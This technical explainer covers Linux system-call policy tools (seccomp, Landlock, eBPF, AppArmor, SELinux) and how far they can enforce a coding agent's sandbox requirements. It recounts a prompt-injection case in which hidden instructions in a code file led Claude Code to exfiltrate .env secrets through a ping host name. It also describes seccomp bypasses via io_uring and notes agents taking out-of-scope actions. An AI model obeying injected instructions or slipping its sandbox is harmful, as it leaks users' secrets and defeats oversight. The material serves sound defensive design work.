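# System-call policy languages and the gap between system-call rules and intended properties

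## System calls, the rules placed on them, and an agent with five requirements

A program can do arithmetic on its own memory directly, but it must make a system call to open a file, start another program or contact a server. A system call is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. System-call policy languages are notations for stating which system calls the kernel should allow or refuse for a given program. Administrators have long used them to confine web servers, browsers and containers, so that a flaw in one program does not give an attacker control of the whole machine. Companies that make AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose their actions, now build their sandboxes on the same rules.

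System-call rules refer to files, programs and network addresses. People who run agents mostly care about other things, such as whether a password leaked, whether the tests ran, or whether the agent deleted a file that nobody asked it to delete. A rule about files sometimes settles such a question completely, but often it settles only part of it, and it can be hard to tell which.

### What a system call is

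The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes system calls as the basic interface between applications and the Linux kernel, and lists several hundred of them. Application code usually makes these calls through wrapper functions in a library such as glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The wrapper copies the arguments into processor registers, triggers the call and converts a negative result into an error code. A program can bypass the library but not the kernel, because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode in which the instructions that drive a disk or a network card do not work. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) accordingly calls the system call the only legal crossing between user programs and the kernel. A check in the kernel applies to a Python script, a compiled binary and a shell alike, whereas a check in the library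 would miss any program that bypasses it.

Almost every effect of a program on files, other processes and the network passes through a system call. However, a program can use the call mmap to make a file appear as part of its own memory, then change the file by writing to memory, without a system call for each change. The kernel can refuse when the program opens or maps the file, but not afterwards. Programs can also signal to one another through side channels such as timing or processor load, which rules about files or connections don't cover.

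### What a reference monitor must do

The standard for a component that checks such requests dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents a specialist panel's work on this problem. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs on it. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program with a list of authorised references. The list is a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object (such as a file) and entries such as read, write or execute.

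Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must resist tampering. It must run on every reference, which security engineers now call complete mediation. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the first two conditions.

The study applied them to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register resembled a reference monitor in that it kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not cover every reference. Counting GCOS III itself as the monitor would not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it in a number of exercises.

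Linux does much worse on size. Its kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, many of them in device drivers, so nothing inside it strictly meets the third condition. Agent sandboxes rely on it anyway, largely because it does well on the second. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* applies Anderson's scheme to modern systems by treating system calls as the requests, processes as the subjects, and files and network sockets as the objects.

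A monitor could meet all three conditions, being tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and fully verified, and still enforce a matrix that does not express what its owner wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes that engineers treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a process, and put a reference monitor between the model and the world. The paper acknowledges that correct enforcement does not establish that the policy captures what users intended, and lists checking this as an open research problem.

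### The rule mechanisms

A Linux seccomp filter is a small program, attached to a process, that allows or refuses each system call by its number and raw argument values. SELinux and AppArmor work further inside the kernel, at Linux Security Module hooks, the points where the kernel has already identified the object and calls a security module to approve the operation. Both provide mandatory access control, meaning rules that the confined program and its user cannot relax. SELinux attaches labels to processes and files and has rules about which labels may act on which, while an AppArmor profile lists the file paths a program may use. Landlock uses the same hooks, but an ordinary process can use it without an administrator to give up some of its own access, mainly to parts of the file tree. Its child processes inherit the restriction.

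eBPF is the most general of the five. An eBPF program is code that the kernel verifies, loads and runs at chosen events, and it can keep state from one event to the next. It began as a way to filter network packets, and the kernel's verifier makes sure before loading that the program will terminate and will stay within the memory it may touch.

On macOS the counterpart is Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework that applies a profile to a process and its children. Agent sandboxes on Linux also use bubblewrap, which has no rule language of its own. It starts a command with a restricted view of the file system, in which much of the disk is read-only or absent.

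### How a coding agent runs commands

A language model only produces text. In explaining its shell tool for developers, OpenAI says that a model can only propose shell commands, and that an orchestrator has to run them and pass the results back until the task is complete. In coding agents, the software around the model is usually called the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex as a loop that takes the user's input and uses the model to generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command".

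Suppose the model calls a tool to run the project's tests. The harness reads the tool call, applies its permission settings, perhaps asks the user, and starts a shell. The shell starts the test runner, which may start a compiler, a database and several more processes. When they finish, the harness collects the printed output and the exit status (zero for success, by convention) and adds them to the model's input for its next turn. By then, the one tool call has led to a tree of processes and probably thousands of system calls.

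The two natural places to put a check are the harness and the kernel. The harness can inspect the full text of a command and the conversation that led to it, but it can't observe what the command does once it is running. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for enforcing agents' rules in the kernel, gives the example of a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The harness receives a request to run the script, and the word "commit" never appears. A check in the kernel covers the whole process tree, including scripts, but it works on low-level requests without the conversation.

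An operating-system sandbox takes the second position. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, covers shell commands and the processes they start. The harness runs outside the sandbox, as do its built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, its hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain moments) and its local MCP servers (add-on programs that supply further tools). A sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool, which follows the harness's own permission rules. Whether the kernel rule applies therefore depends on which tool the model picks. Users who want everything behind one boundary have to run the harness itself in a container or a virtual machine.

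Anthropic added the sandbox because of how users handled permission prompts. *How we contain Claude across products*, its engineering post of May 2026, reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. With a sandbox that allowed reading, confined writing to the workspace and denied network access by default, the number of prompts fell by 84%. The file and network limits only work together. Anthropic explained when it introduced the feature that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys (login credentials for other machines), and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

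A person who is still reading the approval prompts can judge whether a command makes sense for the task. The sandbox checks only whether the request falls inside the boundary, but that boundary holds even when the model has gone wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) makes the same distinction between what someone persuades a model to decide and what happens once the decision reaches the operating system, where an attacker with full control of the model gains nothing from an action that the system refuses.

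### The worked example

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a software project and delete one obsolete file. The project is a folder tracked by the version-control program Git, with a copy on a hosting service such as GitHub. The agent has a shell, and the developer has five requirements for it.

- R1: writes stay inside the project folder.
- R2: the contents of .env do not leave the machine. By convention this file holds the project's secrets, such as passwords and API keys.
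- R3: the agent commits (records a version in Git) only if the tests have passed since the last edit.
- R4: the agent may push, that is upload, a feature branch, a separate line of work, but may not change the main branch on the hosting service.
- R5: the agent deletes only what the user asked to have deleted.

Developers write such requirements down. Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents, and their examples include "Never push to main directly", "Run the full test suite before committing" and "Data read from .env must not reach the network." These are close to R4, R3 and R2 respectively. Evidence for the fifth requirement comes from Rashidi's survey, which reports that agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and that none of the access-control work it covers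 deals with the problem.

R2 and R5 need careful reading. For most agents the model runs on the vendor's servers, so if the harness's Read tool opens .env, the harness sends the contents off the machine in its next request to the model. Taken literally, R2 forbids this, even though nothing suspicious has happened. R2 also covers altered copies, such as a password written backwards or encoded as a series of network lookups. In one attack analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, hidden instructions in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets from .env and put them into the host name it gave to ping, a tool for testing connections that the harness let run without approval. Looking up the name sent the secrets to the attacker. R5 concerns the user's files, because compilers and Git constantly create and remove temporary ones and no developer means to forbid that.

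### What reaches the kernel

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for recording what agents do, describes how a request to find and fix a bug in a login module could lead to system calls that open files, start the compiler gcc and start Python for the tests. The session in the worked example is similar but ends with an upload and a deletion. The table lists the main kinds of call in the order in which they first matter. The first four recur throughout.

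| System call | In the session | What it tells the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| clone | the harness starts a shell; the shell starts other programs | which process is the parent of the new one |
| execve | a new process becomes the test runner, git or a script | the path of the program and its list of arguments |
| openat | a program opens a source file, or .env | a path, and whether the program wants to read or write |
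| write | a program saves an edit, or sends data over an open connection | a number standing for the open file or connection, and some bytes |
| connect | git contacts the hosting service | a numeric address and port, usually with no host name |
| unlinkat | a program removes the obsolete file | the name to remove and the folder it is in |

Git normally encrypts its traffic before it reaches the kernel, so the bytes in a write don't reveal the branch name. The last row also doesn't show every way to destroy the user's work. A program can open a file with a flag that empties it, or move another file over it.

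*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system designed around agents, observes that system calls like those in the table are neutral in isolation but very powerful in combination. Steinder and Franke add that no existing operating-system abstraction distinguishes reversible operations from irreversible ones. A write that changes a scratch file and a write that sends a destructive command to the hosting service are the same kind of event.

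### The semantic gap

Researchers call the distance between system calls and what people mean the semantic gap, but they define it differently. *AgentSight* places it between an agent's intention and its low-level actions. Someone watching the system calls cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked one writing malicious code. *ActPlane* places it between an instruction and the commands that would satisfy it, so "run the tests" cannot become a rule until someone has found out which command runs the tests in that project. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a mismatch of levels. In ordinary software, for example, the operating system can decide which files a browser may write, but only the browser can decide which cookies go to which website.

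All three reduce to asking, for each requirement, whether some rule over these events holds exactly when the requirement does. Let *t*(*s*) be the sequence of events that a session *s* delivers to the kernel. A rule *P* accepts or rejects such sequences, and a requirement *R* is true or false of whole sessions. The rule is exact if *P*(*t*(*s*)) = *R*(*s*) for every session *s*. An inexact rule accepts some session that breaks the requirement, rejects some session that meets it, or both. If two sessions produce the same events but the requirement holds in only one of them, no exact rule exists in any language.

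R1 nearly passes as written because it is already about where files are. However, Claude Code's sandbox by default also lets commands write to a temporary directory outside the project, which ordinary tools need but R1, read literally, forbids.

A system-call rule for R2 can be too strict or too loose. A rule that forbids opening .env is too strict if the project's tests load a database password from it. Forbidding network access instead would block the push that R4 allows, and permitting both would allow the secret to leak. The developer wants a rule that links the events, such as "after reading this file, restrict the network, and carry the restriction along through any intermediate file". *ContractWarden* (2026), which describes a kernel-level monitor for agents, points out that seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock do not automatically express rules of this form.

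R5 fails the test completely. Suppose the agent runs identical commands and removes the same file in two sessions, but one user asked for the removal and the other asked for a repair. The confined commands make the same system calls in both sessions, so the developer's request would have to be added to the rule from outside, for instance as a list of deletable paths written before the session starts. Enforcing R5 would then depend on whether the list matches the request.

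*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, argues that monitoring with eBPF alone can enforce fixed prohibitions but cannot judge whether an action fits the user's intent or whether several actions together break a policy. The claim about combined actions looks too strong. *ActPlane* runs on eBPF and carries labels from file to process to connection so that it can judge actions in combination, so a rule for R2 or R3 is at least conceivable. The claim about intent holds, because even if the kernel records every event in the session, it has no record of what the developer asked for.

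## What seccomp filters, Landlock and eBPF programs can check

The checks a rule can express depend largely on when the kernel evaluates it. A seccomp filter runs as the system call enters the kernel, when it can check only a few numbers from the processor's registers. Landlock checks and eBPF programs at LSM hooks run later, after the kernel has determined which file or address those numbers refer to.

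### What a seccomp filter receives

Seccomp began as a strict mode in which a thread could only read and write files it already had open, exit, or return from a signal handler. Since version 3.5 Linux has also accepted custom filters, and Docker, Android and many agent sandboxes use these. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a filter is a program of at most 4,096 instructions in classic BPF, the small instruction set that eBPF later extended. At each system call the kernel runs the filter on a read-only record with four fields:

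- `nr`, the number of the system call. On ordinary 64-bit Intel and AMD machines (x86-64), openat is 257 and socket is 41.
- `arch`, a code for the architecture whose calling convention the program used.
- `instruction_pointer`, the address of the machine instruction that made the call.
- `args`, six 64-bit values, which are the call's raw arguments.

The filter can load 32-bit words from this record, compare them with constants, jump forward and return an action. The actions, in descending order of precedence, are to kill the whole process, kill only the thread that made the call, send the program a signal, return an error number without executing the call, pass the call to a supervising process, notify a tracer such as a debugger, log the call and let it run, and let it run without logging.

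A process can install several seccomp filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and takes the action with the highest precedence, so an extra filter can tighten the rules but never relax them. Child processes inherit the filters. Filters stay in force when a process starts a new program, and nobody can remove them before the process exits.

An unprivileged process can install a seccomp filter if it first sets a flag called no_new_privs, which stops it and its descendants from gaining privileges by running programs such as sudo. Otherwise, it needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. According to the manual page, without the flag an attacker could write a filter that makes the call for giving up root privileges return success without doing anything, then start a privileged program under that filter. The program would keep running as root after trying to give up root privileges.

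### A filter that refuses network sockets

To open a network connection, a program first calls socket. The first argument is a number that identifies the address family: 1 for connections between programs on the same machine, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. The following filter, adapted from the manual page's example, refuses all but local sockets.

```
0  load arch
1  if it is not x86-64, kill the process
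2  load nr
3  if nr is greater than 0x3FFFFFFF, kill the process
4  if nr is not 41 (socket), allow the call
5  load the lower half of args[0]
6  if it is 1 (local sockets), allow the call
7  return the error "operation not permitted"
```

Half of the filter checks which convention a call number belongs to. A 64-bit program can also make calls by the old 32-bit convention, where number 102 is socketcall, a call that can open sockets. In the 64-bit convention, 102 is getuid, which returns the user's identity. Without lines 0 and 1, the filter would allow a 32-bit request for a socket because its number is 102, not 41. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls filtering on the number without checking the architecture the biggest pitfall. Line 3 handles a third convention, x32, which has the same architecture code as x86-64 and differs only in setting one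 high bit of the call number.

Line 5 loads only the lower half of the argument for a similar reason. The kernel ignores the upper 32 bits of the address family, but the filter receives all 64. If a rule refused a socket only when the whole value equalled 2, a program could put 2 in the lower half and any nonzero value in the upper half, and the kernel would still open an IPv4 socket. The manual page recommends listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, partly because a program can often change how a value is represented without changing its meaning. Line 6 follows that advice, but line 4 allows every call other than socket.

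### Why a filter cannot name a folder

A seccomp filter cannot enforce R1, the requirement that writes stay inside the project folder. The call openat takes a number for a starting directory, the memory address where the path begins, some flags and a permission mode. When an agent opens `src/login.py`, the record contains the address of the path but not its text. If the program builds its paths in the same stretch of memory each time, opening `.env` produces the same six values. The filter then cannot distinguish the two sessions, although only one breaks the requirement. The same limitation applies to connect, which also takes the memory address of its destination.

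The kernel's developers deliberately barred seccomp's BPF programs from following pointers, because another thread could change the memory they point to between the filter's check and the kernel's own read, a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. A filter can pass the call to a supervising process that does read the memory, but this brings the race back unless the supervisor takes special care.

A filter can still check the flags, since they are a plain number. It can refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, but an agent that has to fix a bug needs to write to some files. The filter can't check the flags of openat2, a newer version of the call, because they are also in memory behind a pointer.

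Classic BPF also can't store anything from one call to the next. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from runc, the program that launches Docker containers. When runc needs its administrative privilege to install the filter, it has to install it before giving up that privilege, and only then makes the execve call that starts the container's own program. The filter must therefore allow execve, and it continues to allow it for the container's whole life. Classic BPF can't express "allow this call once", or any rule like R3, where the verdict on a commit depends on earlier events.

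Seccomp still does its own job despite these limits. The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for reducing how much kernel code a program can reach. Blocking a few hundred calls that a program never uses keeps it from reaching any bugs in those calls. Because of the limits, though, an agent sandbox needs something else to control file access.

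The list of calls also has to be maintained, because programs mostly make system calls through the C library, which can change the calls it uses between versions. When glibc 2.26 switched its open function from the open call to openat, a filter that allowed open but not openat would have stopped programs from opening files.

### Requests that bypass the filter

io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output. A program shares a queue in memory with the kernel and places requests in it, such as opening a file, creating a socket or connecting to an address. The requests do the same work as system calls, but they aren't system calls, so the kernel doesn't run seccomp filters on them. LWN, a news site on Linux development, concludes that a program with access to io_uring almost certainly has a way around its seccomp sandbox. The socket filter above has exactly this hole until someone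 adds a line refusing io_uring_setup, the call that creates the queue.

Jens Axboe, who leads the development of io_uring, agrees with the complaint. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, Axboe (2026) writes that seccomp was designed around classic synchronous calls, and that software relying on it, such as Docker, can do little except disable io_uring entirely. In February 2026 he submitted a fix, which Linux has since merged. It gives io_uring its own classic BPF filters, and the kernel passes them request data that it has already copied and cleaned (Linux kernel mailing list, *io_uring cBPF filter support*, 2026). The program can no longer change the data being checked, which removes the race that stops seccomp filters from following pointers.

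The Linux man page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* specifies that a filter on a task applies to the queues the task creates afterwards and to its children, which cannot loosen it, but not to queues that already existed. A sandbox therefore has to install the filter before any untrusted code runs, and on an older kernel it still has to turn io_uring off.

### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, does let an ordinary process write rules about specific directories. The kernel's guide, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), describes three steps. The process first creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action for Landlock to control, such as writing files, removing files or connecting over TCP. Landlock will refuse every listed action unless a rule allows it. Next, the process adds rules, each allowing some of these actions beneath one directory or on one port. Finally, it applies the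 ruleset to itself, normally after setting the no_new_privs flag, as with seccomp.

A Landlock rule identifies a directory by an open file descriptor, so it applies to the directory itself rather than to a path string. Landlock's checks run in the kernel's file-opening code, so they also cover files opened through io_uring.

For R1, a launcher would list the rights to write, truncate, create, remove and rename files, allow them only beneath the project folder, and then start the agent's shell. The kernel would then refuse to open a file for writing anywhere else, whether a script or a compiler made the request, even through a symbolic link inside the project. Landlock also refuses a move or link that would give a file more access rights than it had in its old location.

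Salaün lists several calls that Landlock cannot yet restrict, among them chmod, chown and utime, which change a file's permissions, owner and timestamps. An agent confined to the project could still make the user's private SSH key readable to every account on the machine. Landlock therefore matches R1 closely only if R1 covers file contents and not permissions. Landlock also exempts files that the process opened before restricting itself, so the launcher has to close them first.

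Until recently Landlock could restrict much less. The kernel numbers each version of Landlock's interface, and version 1 could not deny truncation, so a program with no right to write a file could still empty it. Version 3 fixed this. Version 4 added limits on TCP ports, version 6 on signals and some local sockets, version 9 on other local sockets, and version 10 on UDP ports. Version 12, covered in the October 2026 guide, added limits on administrative privileges and on the creation of namespaces, which give processes separate views of the system. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents an agent sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, reports that Linux 6.12 provides version 6 and Linux 6.18 only version 7. Many machines therefore lack many of the controls the current guide describes.

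Salaün advises applications to make a best effort by checking the Landlock version and applying whatever the kernel supports. Sandlock instead refuses to start below version 6. Best effort seems right for a program that hardens itself against its own bugs, since a partial sandbox is better than none. It is riskier for R2, because on a kernel with Landlock version 3 the same code would silently drop every network limit, and the developer might still believe that the agent was offline.

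The network rules cover port numbers, not addresses. Almost all web traffic uses port 443, so a rule that lets Git reach the hosting service over the web also lets the agent reach an attacker's server. The guide's example allows port 53 for host name lookups, which the ping attack in the worked example used to send out secrets inside a host name.

A process can apply further rulesets later, up to 16 layers, and there is no call to remove a layer. Every layer must allow an access, as must the system's other access controls. Within one layer, an access is allowed if a rule on the file or any folder above it allows it. If a rule allows reading the project folder, no further rule can exclude the `.env` file inside it, because rules only grant access. The developer could instead grant access to every other file and subfolder separately, but then a new file at the top of the project would be unreadable.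 Moving `.env` out of the folder is simpler, if the tests don't need it.

Landlock's control over deletion is similarly coarse, because the right to remove files applies to everything in a directory. Landlock can limit deletion to certain folders, but it cannot allow one obsolete file to be deleted while protecting the others in the same folder. The policy must also allow deletion in the folders where Git and the build tools keep their temporary files.

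Wang and Zheng's Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that can be fixed before the program starts, such as which folders it may read and which calls are forbidden. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the address passed to connect or the arguments of an execve. It looks up each permitted host name once at the start and holds the program to the resulting addresses. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. It runs without administrator privileges, but it needs the supervisor because neither Landlock nor a seccomp filter can make these run-time decisions.

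### eBPF programs at LSM hooks

An eBPF program at an LSM hook gets better inputs than a seccomp filter and can store them for later use. Its inputs are the arguments of the hook it is attached to (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*). When a process opens a file, the hook supplies the kernel's record of that file, so the check doesn't depend on which path or link the process used. When a process connects to a server, the hook supplies the kernel's copy of the destination address.

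*LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example eBPF program that checks calls to mprotect. This call changes what a process may do with a region of its memory, such as whether it may execute code there. The eBPF program attaches to the hook for mprotect, compares the region with the kernel's record of where the process's heap (its general working memory) begins and ends, and returns an error if the region lies inside the heap. A seccomp filter would receive the region's address and size as plain numbers, but it could not look up the heap's position, which differs from run to run.

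eBPF programs keep state in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several programs can read and update. Maps make it possible to approximate R3, the rule that the agent commits only if the tests have passed since the last edit. One program could record the start time of each test command that exits with status zero. Another could record the last time any project file was opened for writing, and a third could refuse a commit unless the last successful test run started after that. However, test runs tend to write caches and reports into the project folder, and these would count as edits unless someone excluded them. A run of a single test also exits with status zero, so it would count as passing the tests. Similar programs can pass a mark from a file to the process that reads it and on to that process's connections, as ActPlane does for R2.

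Besides checking termination and memory access, the kernel's verifier lets each type of eBPF program call only a fixed set of helper functions, which the kernel provides. These checks protect the kernel from the program but don't test whether the program enforces the intended policy, so a program that guards the wrong folder can still pass.

The kernel documentation reserves these eBPF programs for privileged users, and Wang and Zheng note that developers rarely have free use of administrator rights on their own accounts. The programs also apply to the whole system, so one that enforces an agent's rules must first check whether the current process belongs to the agent. Jia and colleagues point out that the hooks lie deep inside the handling of a call, so a rule there cannot protect the kernel code that runs before the hook, whereas a seccomp filter can block the call on entry to the kernel.

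### The proposal to put eBPF into seccomp

Jia and colleagues tried to combine seccomp and eBPF by letting an ordinary process install seccomp filters written in eBPF. Their filters can keep state in maps, read the clock, make one system call wait until another has finished, and read memory behind pointers. When a filter reads such memory, the kernel either copies the data to a place the process cannot reach or blocks changes to it during the check.

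Some existing eBPF helpers were unsafe for unprivileged users to call. For example, the helpers for storing per-process data needed a pointer to the kernel's record of the process. A malicious filter could have followed that pointer to the records of parent processes and read sensitive kernel data. Jia and colleagues wrote new versions that find the right record themselves and never expose the pointer to the filter.

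They first tested the idea on server programs, which need different calls while starting up than while serving requests. Classic filters can only tighten over time, so the start-up filter has to allow the calls of both phases. The cache server Memcached uses 45 distinct calls at start-up, but a classic filter must allow 101. A filter that records the current phase can allow just the 45, a cut of 55.4%. Across six servers, the cut ranged from 33.6% to 55.4%. They also wrote filters against seven known vulnerabilities. Three limit how often a program may make a call, one refuses an unexpected sequence of calls, and three keep two calls from running at the same time.

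Keeping state in a filter added little overhead. A trivial system call took 244 processor cycles without a filter, 329 with an optimised classic filter and 332 with the eBPF version. With a supervising process it took about 15,000. These measurements come from one machine and a modified kernel, but the large gap between the filters and the supervising process is unlikely to disappear on other systems. The experiments measure protection of the kernel, and none of them tests a requirement about data or purpose. Reading the path behind a pointer wouldn't be enough to check R1 either, because a symbolic link inside the project can lead to a file outside it.

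The kernel's developers have not adopted the proposal. When others offered simpler patches in 2018, seccomp's maintainer Kees Cook replied that he would rather keep classic BPF "until we have an overwhelmingly good reason to use eBPF". Jia and colleagues answer that those patches lacked maps and so could not keep state, but they report that the idea was still very controversial in 2023. One worry is that any user could exploit bugs in the eBPF verifier. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk and include a setting that limits the feature to administrators. Neither the July 2025 manual page nor the current kernel documentation lists an option for eBPF filters, and the io_uring filters of 2026 also use classic BPF.

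### What each mechanism can state

In the table, "exact" means, as in the worked example, that the rule accepts precisely the sessions that meet the requirement. "No" means that the only available rule would also forbid things the requirement allows, for example by blocking every push or every deletion. The entries for R1 cover only what the agent's own processes do, not what other programs might write on their behalf. Only eBPF is rated "exact" for R1, because LSM hooks also cover changes to permissions and ownership.

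Approximations of R2 range from refusing all network sockets, which also blocks the push that R4 allows, to attaching marks that follow the data. For R4, an eBPF program can refuse a git command that names the main branch, but it misses a script that changes the branch through the hosting service's web interface. The "approx." for R5 holds only if someone has written down beforehand what may be deleted.

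| Mechanism | What a rule can inspect | State between events | Who may install it | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | call number, architecture, instruction pointer, six raw values | none | any process that sets no_new_privs | no | approx. | no | no | no |
| Landlock | actions beneath a directory; TCP and UDP ports | none, though a process can add layers | any process that sets no_new_privs | approx. | approx. | no | no | approx. |
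| eBPF at LSM hooks | the kernel's own records of files, processes and addresses | maps | privileged users | exact | approx. | approx. | approx. | approx. |
| Seccomp with eBPF (proposal) | raw values and the memory behind them | maps | any process that sets no_new_privs, unless the administrator restricts it | approx. | approx. | approx. | approx. | approx. |

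## Rules by file path and rules by label: AppArmor and SELinux

A process applies seccomp or Landlock rules to itself, or its launcher applies them just before starting it. The administrator sets AppArmor and SELinux rules, which apply whether or not the program cooperates. Ordinary Linux permissions depend on the user who started a program, and the AppArmor project's primer *Where Do LSMs Fit?* points out that two applications running as the same user have identical access. An agent's shell normally runs as the developer, so it can read whatever the developer can.

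Both modules can limit the agent further, AppArmor by the path of each file and SELinux by a label stored with it.

### An AppArmor profile for the agent

In AppArmor's normal mode, called enforce, the kernel denies a program any access that its profile doesn't allow. A program without a profile runs unconfined. If the harness starts the agent's commands through a program called agent-shell, the following profile confines that program to the project folder and denies it access to `.env`.

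```
1  include <tunables/global>
2  profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent-shell {
3    include <abstractions/base>
4    /usr/** mrix,
5    /home/dev/project/ r,
6    /home/dev/project/** mrwklix,
7    deny /home/dev/project/.env mrwklx,
8  }
```

Line 1 loads variables that the file in line 3 needs. Line 2 names the profile and attaches it to agent-shell. This should be a separate copy of the shell, because a profile on the ordinary shell would also confine the developer's own terminals. Line 3 adds permissions that nearly every program needs, such as loading the C library.

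Line 4 covers everything under `/usr`. Two asterisks match any characters including slashes, while a single asterisk stops at the next slash. The letters allow the agent to read a file (r), map it into memory as executable code (m) and run it (ix). The i stands for inherit, so a compiler or Git started by the agent runs under the same profile. Line 5 lets the agent list the project folder. Line 6 covers everything inside and adds the rights to write (w), lock (k) and create hard links (l), which are extra names for an existing file. Line 7 denies all these rights on `.env`. A working version would need a few more lines, for example for Git's settings and temporary files.

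The order of the lines makes no difference, because a deny rule overrides an allow rule of equal priority. According to the AppArmor 5.0 manual, rules can have priorities from -1000 to 1000, and a higher-priority rule overrides a lower-priority one. Anyone checking line 7 therefore also has to read the included files.

The profile has no network rule, so the agent can't push. In AppArmor 5.0, a network rule can name the remote address and port, while a Landlock rule can name only the port. According to the manual, though, the compiler may broaden such a rule if the profile declares an older set of kernel features. In the manual's example, a rule allowing one port on the local machine ends up allowing TCP connections over IPv4 to any address, and the extra access produces no denial in the log. For R2, that is as bad as Landlock code that silently drops its network limits on an old kernel.

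Other execute modes change the profile when a new program starts. With px, the program switches to its own profile, and the kernel refuses to start it if it has none. With cx, it switches to a child profile written inside the current one, and with ux, it runs unconfined. A cx rule for Git could give Git network access while the test scripts stay offline. But Git can run scripts called hooks, which are in the project folder where the agent can write them, so the child profile must also control what Git starts.

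AppArmor also supports stacking, in which a process runs under several profiles at once and every profile must allow an access for it to succeed. An administrator could stack a general profile for all agents with a stricter one for this project.

### The same policy in SELinux

SELinux began at the US National Security Agency. Loscocco and Smalley, who presented the prototype, explain that the agency wanted mandatory access control flexible enough for mainstream operating systems. Every process and object has a security context, such as `system_u:object_r:agent_project_t:s0`, made up of an SELinux user, a role, a type and a level. Most rules use only the type, which is called a domain when it belongs to a process. The policy also sorts objects into classes such as file, directory and socket, each with its own permissions.

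The standard SELinux types don't distinguish `.env` from the code beside it. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) observe in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* that types in home directories are typically very coarse. The agent's policy therefore needs its own types.

```
 1  type agent_t, domain;
 2  type agent_exec_t, file_type, exec_type;
 3  type agent_project_t, file_type;
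 4  type agent_secret_t, file_type;
 5  role unconfined_r types agent_t;
 6  type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
 7  allow unconfined_t agent_t:process transition;
 8  allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file { entrypoint getattr open read map execute };
 9  allow agent_t bin_t:file { getattr open read map execute execute_no_trans };
10  allow agent_t { home_root_t user_home_dir_t }:dir search;
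11  allow agent_t agent_project_t:dir { getattr search open read write
      add_name remove_name create rename reparent rmdir };
12  allow agent_t agent_project_t:file { getattr setattr open read write append
      create link unlink rename lock map execute execute_no_trans };

13  /usr/local/bin/agent-shell   system_u:object_r:agent_exec_t:s0
14  /home/dev/project(/.*)?      system_u:object_r:agent_project_t:s0
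15  /home/dev/project/\.env      system_u:object_r:agent_secret_t:s0
```

Lines 1 to 4 declare a domain for the agent's processes and types for its shell, the project and the secret. The words after the commas add each type to groups that the distribution's policy already has rules for. One of those rules gives the developer's own processes, which run in the domain unconfined_t, access to all files. Line 5 allows the developer's usual role to appear together with the new domain.

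Lines 6 to 8 move the shell into agent_t. *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2009) describes the kernel's logic. When a transition rule like line 6 matches, the old domain needs permission to execute the file and to make the transition, and the file must be an allowed entry point for the new domain. The developer's domain already has permission to execute the file through the groups in line 2, line 7 grants the transition, and line 8 makes agent-shell the entry point. If no transition rule matches, the new program stays in the old domain, which then needs the execute_no_trans permission. Lines 9 and 12 grant this for installed programs and for the project's scripts, much as ix does in AppArmor.

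SELinux checks each folder on the way to a file, while AppArmor checks only the complete path, so line 10 is needed to let the agent pass through the folders above the project. Line 11 covers the project's folders, and line 12 covers its files. No rule gives agent_t any permission on agent_secret_t, so the kernel refuses access to `.env` without a deny rule.

Lines 13 to 15 belong in a separate file. They are path patterns that the labelling tool restorecon uses to write labels into the files' metadata. When the agent opens a file, the kernel reads the label and doesn't use the patterns. So both policies identify `.env` by its path, but SELinux does so only when the file is labelled.

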